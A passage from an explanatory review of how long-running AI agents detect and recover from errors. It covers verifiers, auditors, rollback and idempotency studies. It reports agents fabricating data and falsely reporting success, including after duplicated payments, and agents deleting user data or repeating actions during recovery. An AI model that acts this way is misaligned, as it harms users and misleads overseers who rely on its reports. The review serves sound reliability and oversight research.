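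The second harness, *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), applies much the same rule to desktop software. It keeps a record of requirements, evidence, and useful values such as file paths. Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier's decision can change its status. A verified requirement can lose that status, for example if a later action overwrites earlier work.

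StructAgent checks the actor's work at three levels. After each turn, a low-level verifier compares screenshots from before and after the action and decides whether the actor should continue or return control to the planner. Whenever control returns to the planner, a milestone verifier reads screenshots, the text of the interface and the actor's recent responses. Only the milestone verifier can mark a requirement as met. If the screen is inconclusive, it can request one read-only test, such as searching a saved file or reading the cells of a spreadsheet. A clear test result overrides the verifier's conclusion from the screen.

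The third check runs when the planner marks the whole task as finished. An auditor re-examines the evidence without access to the planner's reasoning. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet, and it marked the task as finished after entering eight. The auditor rejected this, and the agent filled in the rest. When progress stops altogether, StructAgent can replan, retry, run another check, repair the environment or hand over to a person.

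Wu and colleagues also tested the verifier separately on 354 finished runs. It recognised 81% of the successful ones, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. The scores also imply that a little over a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed, about the same share as with screenshots alone. In a review of 83 failed runs, the verifier was the main cause of failure in 30%, so a system that counts only verified progress can still fail because of verifier errors.

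### How much of the gain comes from the outer loop?

All these systems have favourable results, but a new harness usually changes several things at once. Fourney and colleagues tested the Orchestrator by replacing it with a simpler version that only chose which agent should act next. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files or writing code. With GPT-4o, performance on the 165 validation questions fell by 31%, presumably in relative terms, since the full system answered only about 32% of the test questions correctly.

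The simpler version lacked both ledgers, the plan, the loop detection and the explicit instructions to workers. Much of the drop in performance could therefore come from starting without a plan, even if replanning never helped a stalled run recover. For comparison, removing any single worker reduced performance by 21% to 39%. An experiment to isolate the outer loop's effect would have to keep the first plan and the instructions and disable only replanning.

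The evidence from C-World is weaker. Xi and colleagues compared nine models' rankings after the first turn, before the planner had intervened, with their final rankings. GPT-5.2 dropped five places, while GLM-4.6v rose five. They present this as an ablation of the planner, but if one model rises in a ranking, another has to fall. The comparison shows that models differ in how well they keep going, but not whether any of them would have done worse with the same number of steps and no planner.

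**Extra tools and memory.** StructAgent's largest reported gain is on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Qwen3.5-27B went from 31.6% to 62.2% under the same 100-step limit. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B went from 27.0% to 46.9%, and the stronger MiniMax-M3 from 75.2% to 78.9%. But StructAgent also has a memory built from earlier runs on other tasks, and special commands for editing documents and spreadsheets. Qwen3.5-27B gained most on office tasks, where those commands apply, rising from 26.1% to 71.7%.

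Most of StructAgent's improvement over the bare model was available without requiring a verifier to approve each change in the record. Agent S3, which also plans and recovers from failures but doesn't have this requirement, reached 60.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, two percentage points below StructAgent.

Ma and colleagues' results on OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of desktop tasks, have a similar problem. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 2.8% of tasks on its own and 8.3% with LongHorizon-Harness, but the baseline could use only the graphical interface, one action at a time, while the harness also had a command line. With Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the tasks, the baseline completed 7 and the harness completed 12. Those 12 included only four of the baseline's seven, and the harness scored zero on two of the other three.

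Extra compute cannot explain all of the harness's gains. On WeaveBench, whose tasks mix the graphical interface with the command line, Ma and colleagues tested the same model and agent software with and without the harness. Qwen 3.7-Plus running in Claude Code passed 51.8% of 114 tasks alone and 80.7% with the harness, which used 2.3 times as many tokens. Some of that gain may come from having more chances to get the work right. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the harness raised success from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. On the 17 game tasks in WeaveBench, it raised Opus 4.7's mean score from 0.680 to 0.809 with a third fewer tokens.

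Better memory could still explain the results, because the harness introduces short contexts, separate subtasks, a written record and independent audits together, and Ma and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. The audits use a large share of the tokens, between 19% and 38%, so it matters whether they help enough to justify that use.

The harness also made some results worse. On Terminal-Bench, success on data science tasks fell from 79% to 67% over 24 trials. Ma and colleagues point to tasks whose success conditions the agent cannot fully see. If the manager misreads such a task, it writes the wrong contract, and the auditor then approves work that meets that contract.

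Zheng and colleagues ran the only experiment among these that switches the outer check on and off independently. They tested GLM-5.2 on the 104 tasks of AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark of everyday requests in which a language model scores the results. The mean score was 0.771 with neither task splitting nor verification of the product, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with both. The agent's memory system stayed on throughout, so it cannot account for the differences.

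Verification added 3.3 points on its own, but only 1.7 points when the harness also split the task. Adding verification alone increased the average time only from 27.6 to 29.7 minutes, while the full harness, with both features, averaged 53.6 minutes. The verification-only version also outscored the full harness on 17 tasks.

Even the gain of 3.3 points is probably not all due to repair. In the verification-only version, four of the 104 tasks went to repair, which could have raised the mean by at most 3.8 points. But the number of tasks with a score of zero fell from nine to two, so at least three must have improved for some other reason. The model's outputs vary from run to run, so differences of this size could partly be luck. In the full version, nine tasks went to repair and six of them then passed the verifier.

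OneDayAgent's record score is also weak evidence of how much its outer loop helps. The full harness beat Codex with GPT-5.5 by 0.821 to 0.664, but GLM-5.2 scored 0.771 with both features switched off. Most of that lead came from the model and the rest of the harness.

The experiment isolates the effect of a single check at the end of a task, followed by a repair if needed. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of repeated checks during a task while holding compute, tools and memory constant.

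| System | What starts the outer loop | What it reads | What it may change | Reported result | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, Fourney and colleagues | A new task or a third stall | Task ledger and the team's conversation | Ledger, plan and agents' contexts | 31% fall on GAIA without the full Orchestrator (GPT-4o) | Ledgers, planning, instructions and loop detection together |
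| C-World, Xi and colleagues | Results from the actor | Subgoal graph and the actor's record | Subgoal status and feedback to the actor | Changes in the ranking of nine models on 50 tasks | Nothing, as there is no run of equal length without the planner |
| LongHorizon-Harness, Ma and colleagues | The end of each subtask | Task, record and audit reports; the auditor also inspects the computer | Record of progress and next subtask | 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench; 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Qwen 3.7-Plus) | The whole harness; compute also rises on WeaveBench but falls on Terminal-Bench |
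| StructAgent, Wu and colleagues | The actor returning control or a claim that the task is finished | Screenshots, interface text, recent responses and read-only tests | Status of requirements, plan and recovery method | 31.6% to 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified (Qwen3.5-27B) | The whole harness, including memory and special office commands |
| OneDayAgent, Zheng and colleagues | Completion of the final product | Original request, subtask answers and files | The faulty part of the product | 0.771 to 0.804 on AgentIF-OneDay with verification alone (GLM-5.2) | One final check with repair, apart from variation between runs |

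## Do the checks notice the errors?

Success rates for whole harnesses don't show how often a check, or the agent itself, noticed an error. Rahman and colleagues measured this directly, in the same study that supplied the error rates for the two-state model. They collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were on Terminal-Bench (tasks in a Linux terminal), 565 on versions of SWE-bench, and 102 on BixBench (biological data analysis). They call the terminal tasks "computer use", although the agents typed commands instead of clicking through windows. Most of the models were from the same generation as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

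Even people with the complete record of a run sometimes disagreed about where it went wrong. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, judging every decision by what the agent knew at the time. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

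### After the first mistake

The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent recovered, meaning it still solved the task, in 30.5% of these. Language models then searched the agent's later reasoning for any acknowledgement of the mistake and found none in 38.5% of the runs. Agents therefore noticed about twice as many mistakes as they recovered from. When they noticed a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

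The last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, more often in terminal tasks (87.6%) than in software engineering (70.7%).

In another 588 failed runs (43% of all failures), the annotators could not identify a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. A reviewer looking for a single wrong step would not find one in such a run.

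### Why noticing and recovery come apart

The averages hide a large difference between software engineering and terminal work. In software engineering, the agents' own reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they went on to solve 72% of the tasks. In terminal work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. (These success rates cover only runs with a first mistake.)

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In a software project, a failing test or a crash report can expose a fault the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks offer less of this feedback, so an agent may know that something is wrong but not whether its latest fix worked.

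Within each group, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed the mistake. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't. Combining the two groups would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed mistakes more often in terminal tasks, where they rarely recovered.

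Feedback from tests is a plausible explanation, but probably not the whole one. An agent that fixes its code after a failing test will usually mention the problem in its reasoning, and the judges counted such reactions as noticing. If tests accounted for most recoveries, agents that noticed their mistakes should have recovered more often than the rest. Some mistakes may instead have been too minor to make the task fail, or the agents may have corrected them in passing. Mistakes in the software tasks may also have been easier to recover from. Rahman and colleagues did not run the same tasks with and without test feedback, and they call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples were small.

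### Can another model find the mistake?

An outer loop can use a different model to find errors. To test this, Rahman and colleagues built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs from their collection. A judge reads a finished run and either names the step with the first mistake or reports that there is none. The strongest of six frontier models found the exact step in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the faulty terminal runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake also counted as correct, the best results rose to about half. On the science tasks, where runs averaged only about ten steps, the best judge found the exact step 63.2% of the time.

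Judges score higher at deciding whether a run contains any mistake, reaching up to 88% on terminal tasks, but a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. This is because three-quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark were faulty, and the scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty runs that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. Detection and false alarm rates are more informative, and can be calculated from the published scores and the number of runs of each kind.

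| Judge | Exact first mistake, software | Detection / false alarms, software | Exact first mistake, terminal | Detection / false alarms, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 82% / 55% | 32.3% | 98% / 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 71% / 48% | 29.9% | 97% / 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 32% / 17% | 24.6% | 92% / 51% |

GPT-5.5 caught most of the faulty software runs but also rejected more than half of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the faults. An outer loop would do a lot of needless rework with GPT-5.5 as its judge and let most errors through with Claude Opus 4.6.

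Checks for mistakes also miss some harmful actions. In a separate safety audit, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files. Annotators had labelled 54% of these actions as correct, because an action can move the task forward and still do damage. A search for suspicious keywords would have missed 77% of the flagged actions.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model that labeled every step correct would be right most of the time. To avoid rewarding this, they multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect ones and used the product as the main part of the training reward for faulty runs. The product is zero if every step gets the same label. After training on software and terminal runs, Scout located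 first mistakes in new runs of these kinds better than the much larger frontier judges. It could also locate mistakes in the science tasks, which were not part of its training.

Scout also improved results when it chose among several attempts at the same task, a method called best-of-*N* selection. Compared with a single attempt, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench. The largest gain amounts to seven or eight of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash made the choice instead, success on SWE-bench Verified was almost as high, at 77.4%.

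The selector only has to pick the best of several finished runs. It doesn't correct a run in progress, so it fails if all the runs are bad. It also requires several full attempts at each task, and any outside effects of the rejected attempts remain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could interrupt a run as soon as it goes wrong, but they didn't test this.

**Monitoring a run in progress.** *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a mid-run check. The researchers examined 1,184 failed terminal runs and marked the error that decided each outcome. Half of these errors occurred by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, but the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. An outer loop that waits for a visible sign will therefore often act too late.

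They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. When given only the task's name, the model caught 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. It raised few false alarms, flagging only 2–3% of the early extracts from successful runs. But it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failing runs before they were past recovery.

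The requirements helped most with errors that were hard to detect without them. When an agent had ignored an instruction, the detection rate rose from 3% to 22%. For obstacles in the environment, such as a blocked resource, the rate rose only from 38% to 42%, because the agent's behaviour already showed that something was wrong.

### Can a model find its own mistakes by rereading?

In the simplest outer loop, the model rereads its work without any new information. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

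Earlier papers had reported gains from similar methods, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With the same help, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%, because only wrong answers were revised. Without it, GPT-3.5 spoiled more right answers on the maths problems than it corrected wrong ones. As in the 100-step example, the risk of spoiling right answers is greatest for accurate models.

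*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) argued that the main difficulty is finding the error, since models could often correct a mistake once told where it was. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) objected that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, is zero. But Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature, with a prompt that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Self-correction still lowered its accuracy on the maths problems from 91.5% to 88.0%, so these conditions may help but did not guarantee an improvement.

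Models may miss errors partly because the errors are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. A model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but it might not correct the same statement in its own answer. Across 14 models that did not reason before answering, the chance of reaching the right final answer was 64.5% lower on average when the error was the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui attributed the effect to training examples, which rarely showed a model correcting itself.

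The effect was much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had actually made but presented them as someone else's work, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Presenting an agent's work as another agent's may therefore help, but it is unlikely to expose most real mistakes.

Models that reason before answering reread their work, often at length. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight such models did on maths problems after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These results show that a long passage of checking is weak evidence that an agent has found its errors. The low rate of correction doesn't measure detection directly, though, because many first answers were right and needed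 no change.

Rereading works better when an answer is easier to check than to find. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with logic puzzles in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that a whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only takes substituting the values. Rereading removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, some models changed as many as 13% from right to wrong. Within one of the reasoning benchmarks, question types that were easier to check tended to show larger gains.

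**Do stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors?** *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors. On 500 school maths problems, DeepSeek-Chat answered 94% correctly and fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and fixed 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 70% correctly and fixed 29.1%. Li suggests that stronger models make few simple calculation errors, so those that remain are mostly "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem.

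The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five, so its true correction rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%, which includes the results for both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, and all three are old.

Newer results are mixed on whether stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors. Stav and colleagues tested five models, of which Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate. It fixed all of its few errors on the logic puzzles, but only about 9% of its errors on open-ended reasoning questions, where the weaker models fixed 14% to 24%. On the multiple-choice questions in the same benchmark, it fixed 25%, more than three of the four weaker models. On desktop tasks, Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, against 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.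 A detection rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor, because the successor makes different errors.

Li also found that detecting an error and correcting it can be almost unrelated. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet corrected 29% when asked to verify its solution. A model can correct an error it hasn't detected by solving the problem again.

### Which errors become visible?

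Agents notice some errors almost at once. In the desktop and web runs of Duan and colleagues, agents typically recognized an error about one step after it occurred. This timing covers only errors that the agents later resolved, so it excludes the ones they never noticed. Duan and colleagues also counted small slips, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted only decisions that led away from a solution.

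Other errors produce no signal for a long time. Zhao, Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move there. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong directory and learned of the problem only at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

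Agents don't always act on visible error signals either. In the study of 95 failed runs that includes the "Alex Turner" run, Wang and colleagues found evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action in 72% of runs, but the agents acted on it in only seven runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues found visible error signals in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent had acted on at least one signal before the run was past recovery in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

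Agents can also create their own feedback by writing tests, but these tests may be based on the same misunderstanding that caused the error. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on building software features in stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents never saw the results. After a failed stage, the agent didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. This figure was above 90% for every agent, so better models alone have not solved the problem. The figure covers only errors that the agent's checks had already missed in an earlier stage, which are harder to notice than the average error.

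The result of the agents' last self-test in a stage gave almost no indication of whether that stage was faulty. By the published counts, about 15% of the faulty stages ended with a failing self-test, compared with about 13% of the sound ones. These figures leave out errors that the agents found and fixed earlier in a stage.

Wang, Wu and colleagues checked 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a written specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet, so the agents had the right information but wrote tests for the wrong behaviour. When one of the agents' own tests failed at the end of a stage, they dismissed the failure as unrelated or as an older problem in 321 of 367 cases. They first ran the same test on the original code, to see whether it failed there too, in only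 23 of those 321 cases.

Feedback from outside the agent can also mislead. If a broken test rejects sound code, an agent that responds to the test will make the code worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that the harness determine whether the fault lies in the work, the environment or the test before it asks for another attempt.

Checks are most likely to catch an error when the environment soon returns a result that would look different if the work were wrong, and that doesn't depend on how the agent interpreted the task. If the environment doesn't return such a result unprompted, the outer loop has to request one. In the website run, running `git status` at step 3 would have exposed the mistake twenty steps earlier. A reviewer also needs the requirements, because some errors are visible only when the work is compared with them.

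## When an error is noticed, does the agent repair it?

A moderate chance of repair can make a long run much more likely to avoid failure. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never repair errors, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, that share rises to about 60%. These rates are illustrative, and experiments on real agents suggest that repair is much rarer.

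### Tracing the error in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied what happens between an error and the failure it causes, using 95 failed runs from public collections. Magentic-One produced 29 of them, and 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager model assembles a team of specialist agents. The other seven came from a mixed collection. Most tasks were research questions, and some involved programming. (The "Alex Turner" run comes from a different benchmark and is not one of the 95.)

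For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields. It first identified the origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It then traced the resulting false belief or faulty file to the symptom, the point where the agents gave their final answer or the run ended. It also noted any evidence against the error, whether anyone flagged a problem, how the agents responded, and whether the response removed the error. It had to tie each step to a specific place in the record so that a reader could check it.

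The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its symptom was two-thirds of the run. In 42% of runs, the fault began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it began with a fabrication. For example, some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool then reported success. Another 11% began with a misread or dropped observation. These errors took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for fabrications.

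In 68 runs (72%) there was evidence against the error, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the fault entered. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence and did nothing with it. In 41 of these nobody mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

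An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, including at least five without an explicit flag. They usually replanned or retried. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a report appeared in 2019. After several empty searches, the orchestrator detects the stall and tells the agent to try a different search engine, and later a library catalogue. Every search still uses the wrong year, so the agent soon stalls again. To repair the error, the agent has to recheck the year. StructAgent's recovery step is meant to help with this by determining, before it chooses a response, whether the last attempt lacked evidence, conflicted with a verified requirement, kept failing under the same strategy or met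 an obstacle in the environment. Wu and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so the value of this diagnosis is unknown.

The same problem limits rollback, which Claude judged sufficient in only 35 runs. In another 56, a restored agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. In the remaining four, the error had already reached shared state, which restoring one agent doesn't change.

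A checkpoint also cannot detect an error, so something else has to trigger the rollback. This is probably why checkpointing appeared only once when Claude listed the controls that would have both observed and reached each error. An independent judge reading the unused evidence appeared in 74% of runs, a task contract fixed at the start in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%.

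The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent repaired its error and then succeeded. Even in failed runs, a repaired error doesn't count as the origin, because its consequences did not reach the failure. Human annotators had separately marked a decisive error in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these the marked error came before the origin that Claude chose. In most of the 11, the agent had repaired the marked error and then failed because of another one. The study describes unrepaired errors well but doesn't measure how often repair succeeds.

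Some of the Magentic-One agents may also have lost the chance to repair anything. In 55% of those runs, the harness issued a final answer that no agent had produced, typically after the model provider's content filter blocked a call and stopped the orchestrator.

The annotation is also uncertain because no person independently annotated a sample to measure agreement with Claude. However, the step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 labelled runs. The judgements about controls are hypothetical because no reruns tested them.

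### Putting agents back into their own mistakes

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured repair directly in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* by putting agents back into situations that followed their own errors. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks. Annotators located the error that made each run fail and corrected unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each restored situation contained one error. The agent then took over either immediately after the error or up to 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 test situations.

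Without help, GPT 5.5 noticed the error in 37.7% of its situations and recovered in 21.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed it in 33.1% and recovered in 23.7%. These errors were probably harder to repair than average, since each had already caused the model to fail the task.

Hu and colleagues repeated every test with two kinds of hint. The first was only a warning that the agent had made an error, while the second also gave the error's type and location. The warning alone produced about a third of the full hint's improvement. The full hint raised recovery by up to 20.3 percentage points, but the strongest models still failed in more than half their runs. Finding the error is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it.

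In one task, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up charges instead. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent could find the true figures only by returning to the billing records. In 67% of attempts to fix errors that had spread between applications, agents never returned to the application where the error began.

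The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they took more than 25 steps after the error, none recovered without a hint, although only 180 of the 2,250 situations tested this delay. Training on examples of repair raised the recovery rate of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by about ten percentage points. Training it on error-free successes instead left the rate unchanged at 0.35%.

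*Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that computer-use agents rarely try to recover from errors on their own, and that accurate recovery improves final results. Inaccurate attempts may take weaker agents further off course.

### Does a new plan help without new information?

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of replanning and of observing the environment again. They ran Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At one point in each run, they showed the agent an outdated observation from two actions earlier. They then continued the run from the same state with and without an intervention.

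Four actions after the outdated observation, asking the agent to replan from what it already knew raised success by 1.5 percentage points, while having it look around again raised success by 13.4 points. This fits the pattern in the 95 failed runs, where the agent made new plans based on old beliefs.

However, success also rose by 10.5 points when the agent performed the extra look but the researchers hid the result. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the new information. The extra look may have interrupted an unproductive sequence of actions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did. The estimates are also imprecise because the experiment covered only 67 tasks.

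When the agent's information was correct, immediate replanning lowered success by 14.9 points and looking again lowered it by 9.0. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found in a separate fault-injection test that reflection alone did not make recovery reliable.

### What retry, replanning, rollback and compensation can undo

A retry repeats the failed action, while replanning chooses different actions from the current state. Rollback restores an earlier state. Compensation takes a new action, such as refunding a payment, to offset the effects of an earlier one.

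Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $1,200. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it retries, the supplier may receive the money twice. A new plan to pay by card could have the same result. Rolling back the agent erases its memory of the attempt but doesn't reverse the payment. A refund helps only if the agent finds out that it paid twice, because refunding the only payment would leave the bill unpaid.

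| Method | What it can repair | What it leaves in place | After the lost confirmation | After deleting a needed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | A temporary failure | False beliefs and completed effects | May pay twice | Does not bring the file back |
| Replanning | A bad plan, if the agent also corrects the belief behind it | Completed effects | May pay again by another route | Can recreate the file if its contents are available elsewhere |
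| Rollback | Beliefs and files covered by the saved state | Outside effects and faults already in the saved state | The payment stands, but the agent no longer knows it tried to pay | Restores the file if the saved state includes it |
| Compensation | Effects that another action can offset | Effects that no action can offset | Can refund an extra payment | Can restore a backup, if one exists |

The agent should find out what happened before choosing any of these methods, since even a simple retry benefits from this. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that when simulated hardware faults corrupted the models' output, agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls. They did this by seeing that the intended change had not happened, or by comparing the call with the tool's required format, and then sending a corrected call.

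Researchers have rarely measured how well rollback works for agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 27 of 435 works on agent memory and state dealt with rollback, and none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared rollback with other ways of continuing after a failed attempt.

One harness saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which hypotheses it ruled out. The harness restores that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. The note gives the restored agent a reason to choose differently, which an ordinary restore does not.

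Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Both models completed more tasks when they rewound than when they continued from the current state, restarted from the beginning with notes, or continued with a safety reviewer. Agents that restarted also had notes, so the notes alone cannot explain why rewinding did better. A likely reason is that rewinding keeps sound early work.

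After each submission, the test system showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. The experiment therefore measures repair after reliable detection, and an agent that has to find its own errors would probably gain less. AgentRewind restores only the workspace, not outside services.

### When the outside world keeps the change

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents before, during and after a change to a simulated outside service. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four workflows, counting only cases where the agent could complete the same task without the fault.

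| When the fault occurred | Retry | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

If an error occurs before an action changes anything, the agent can safely retry because there is nothing to duplicate. If it occurs after the change is complete, a check can show that the action has already succeeded. A half-finished change is harder to repair because the agent needs a way to complete or remove it. In one workflow, a leftover lock file blocked Git, and the harness had no built-in way to fix this. Sah and colleagues left rollback and compensation out of the comparison because they could not save the state of remote payment and cloud services, and the agents had no predefined reverse actions.

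The most effective remedy was an idempotency key, a label that identifies an operation. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result without repeating the action. The two models recovered from lost confirmations in 33% of cases across 12 workflows when only some services recognised keys, and in 97% when every service did.

Careful checking cannot always replace these keys. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on simulated payments, emails and other actions. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they almost always checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because the check found nothing, the agent sent another request, and then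 both took effect.

Checking alone is not enough, because a lost request and a late one look the same to the agent until the late one arrives. The agent must eventually resend to complete the task if the first request was lost, but the same decision creates a duplicate if the request was only late and the delay is long enough. Waiting works only if the longest possible delay is known.

When the network delivered one request twice, the six models duplicated the action in 74% of episodes. No error appeared to prompt a check. Making a key available for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults that Li tested. Without such protection, an outer loop that relies on the agent's report would usually miss the problem, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later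 refunds it, because the customer was charged twice.

### How a restored agent repeats an action

An agent restored from a saved state may repeat a payment it made after that state was saved. An ordinary program would usually send the same request again, which the service could recognise as a duplicate, but a language model writes the request from scratch, and a small change in its wording or key can make the service treat it as new. Wang and colleagues cite security research that demonstrated such double payments in existing agent frameworks.

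When agents try to repair an error, they can repeat earlier actions without undoing them first. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents write blocks of code that perform several actions. If the third action fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent often rewrites and reruns the whole block. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 143 such naturally occurring failures. The agent did further harm as it continued in 30 of them, or about a quarter when weighted to represent the full collection.

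Twenty of the harmful recoveries duplicated an earlier action. Four deleted something, such as the contents of a shopping cart the user had filled before the task began. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, though Trofimov and Novikov note that these may have been ordinary planning errors rather than results of the recovery. All 30 violations remained at the end of the run. Most of the runs came from older or smaller models, so the rate may be lower for current ones.

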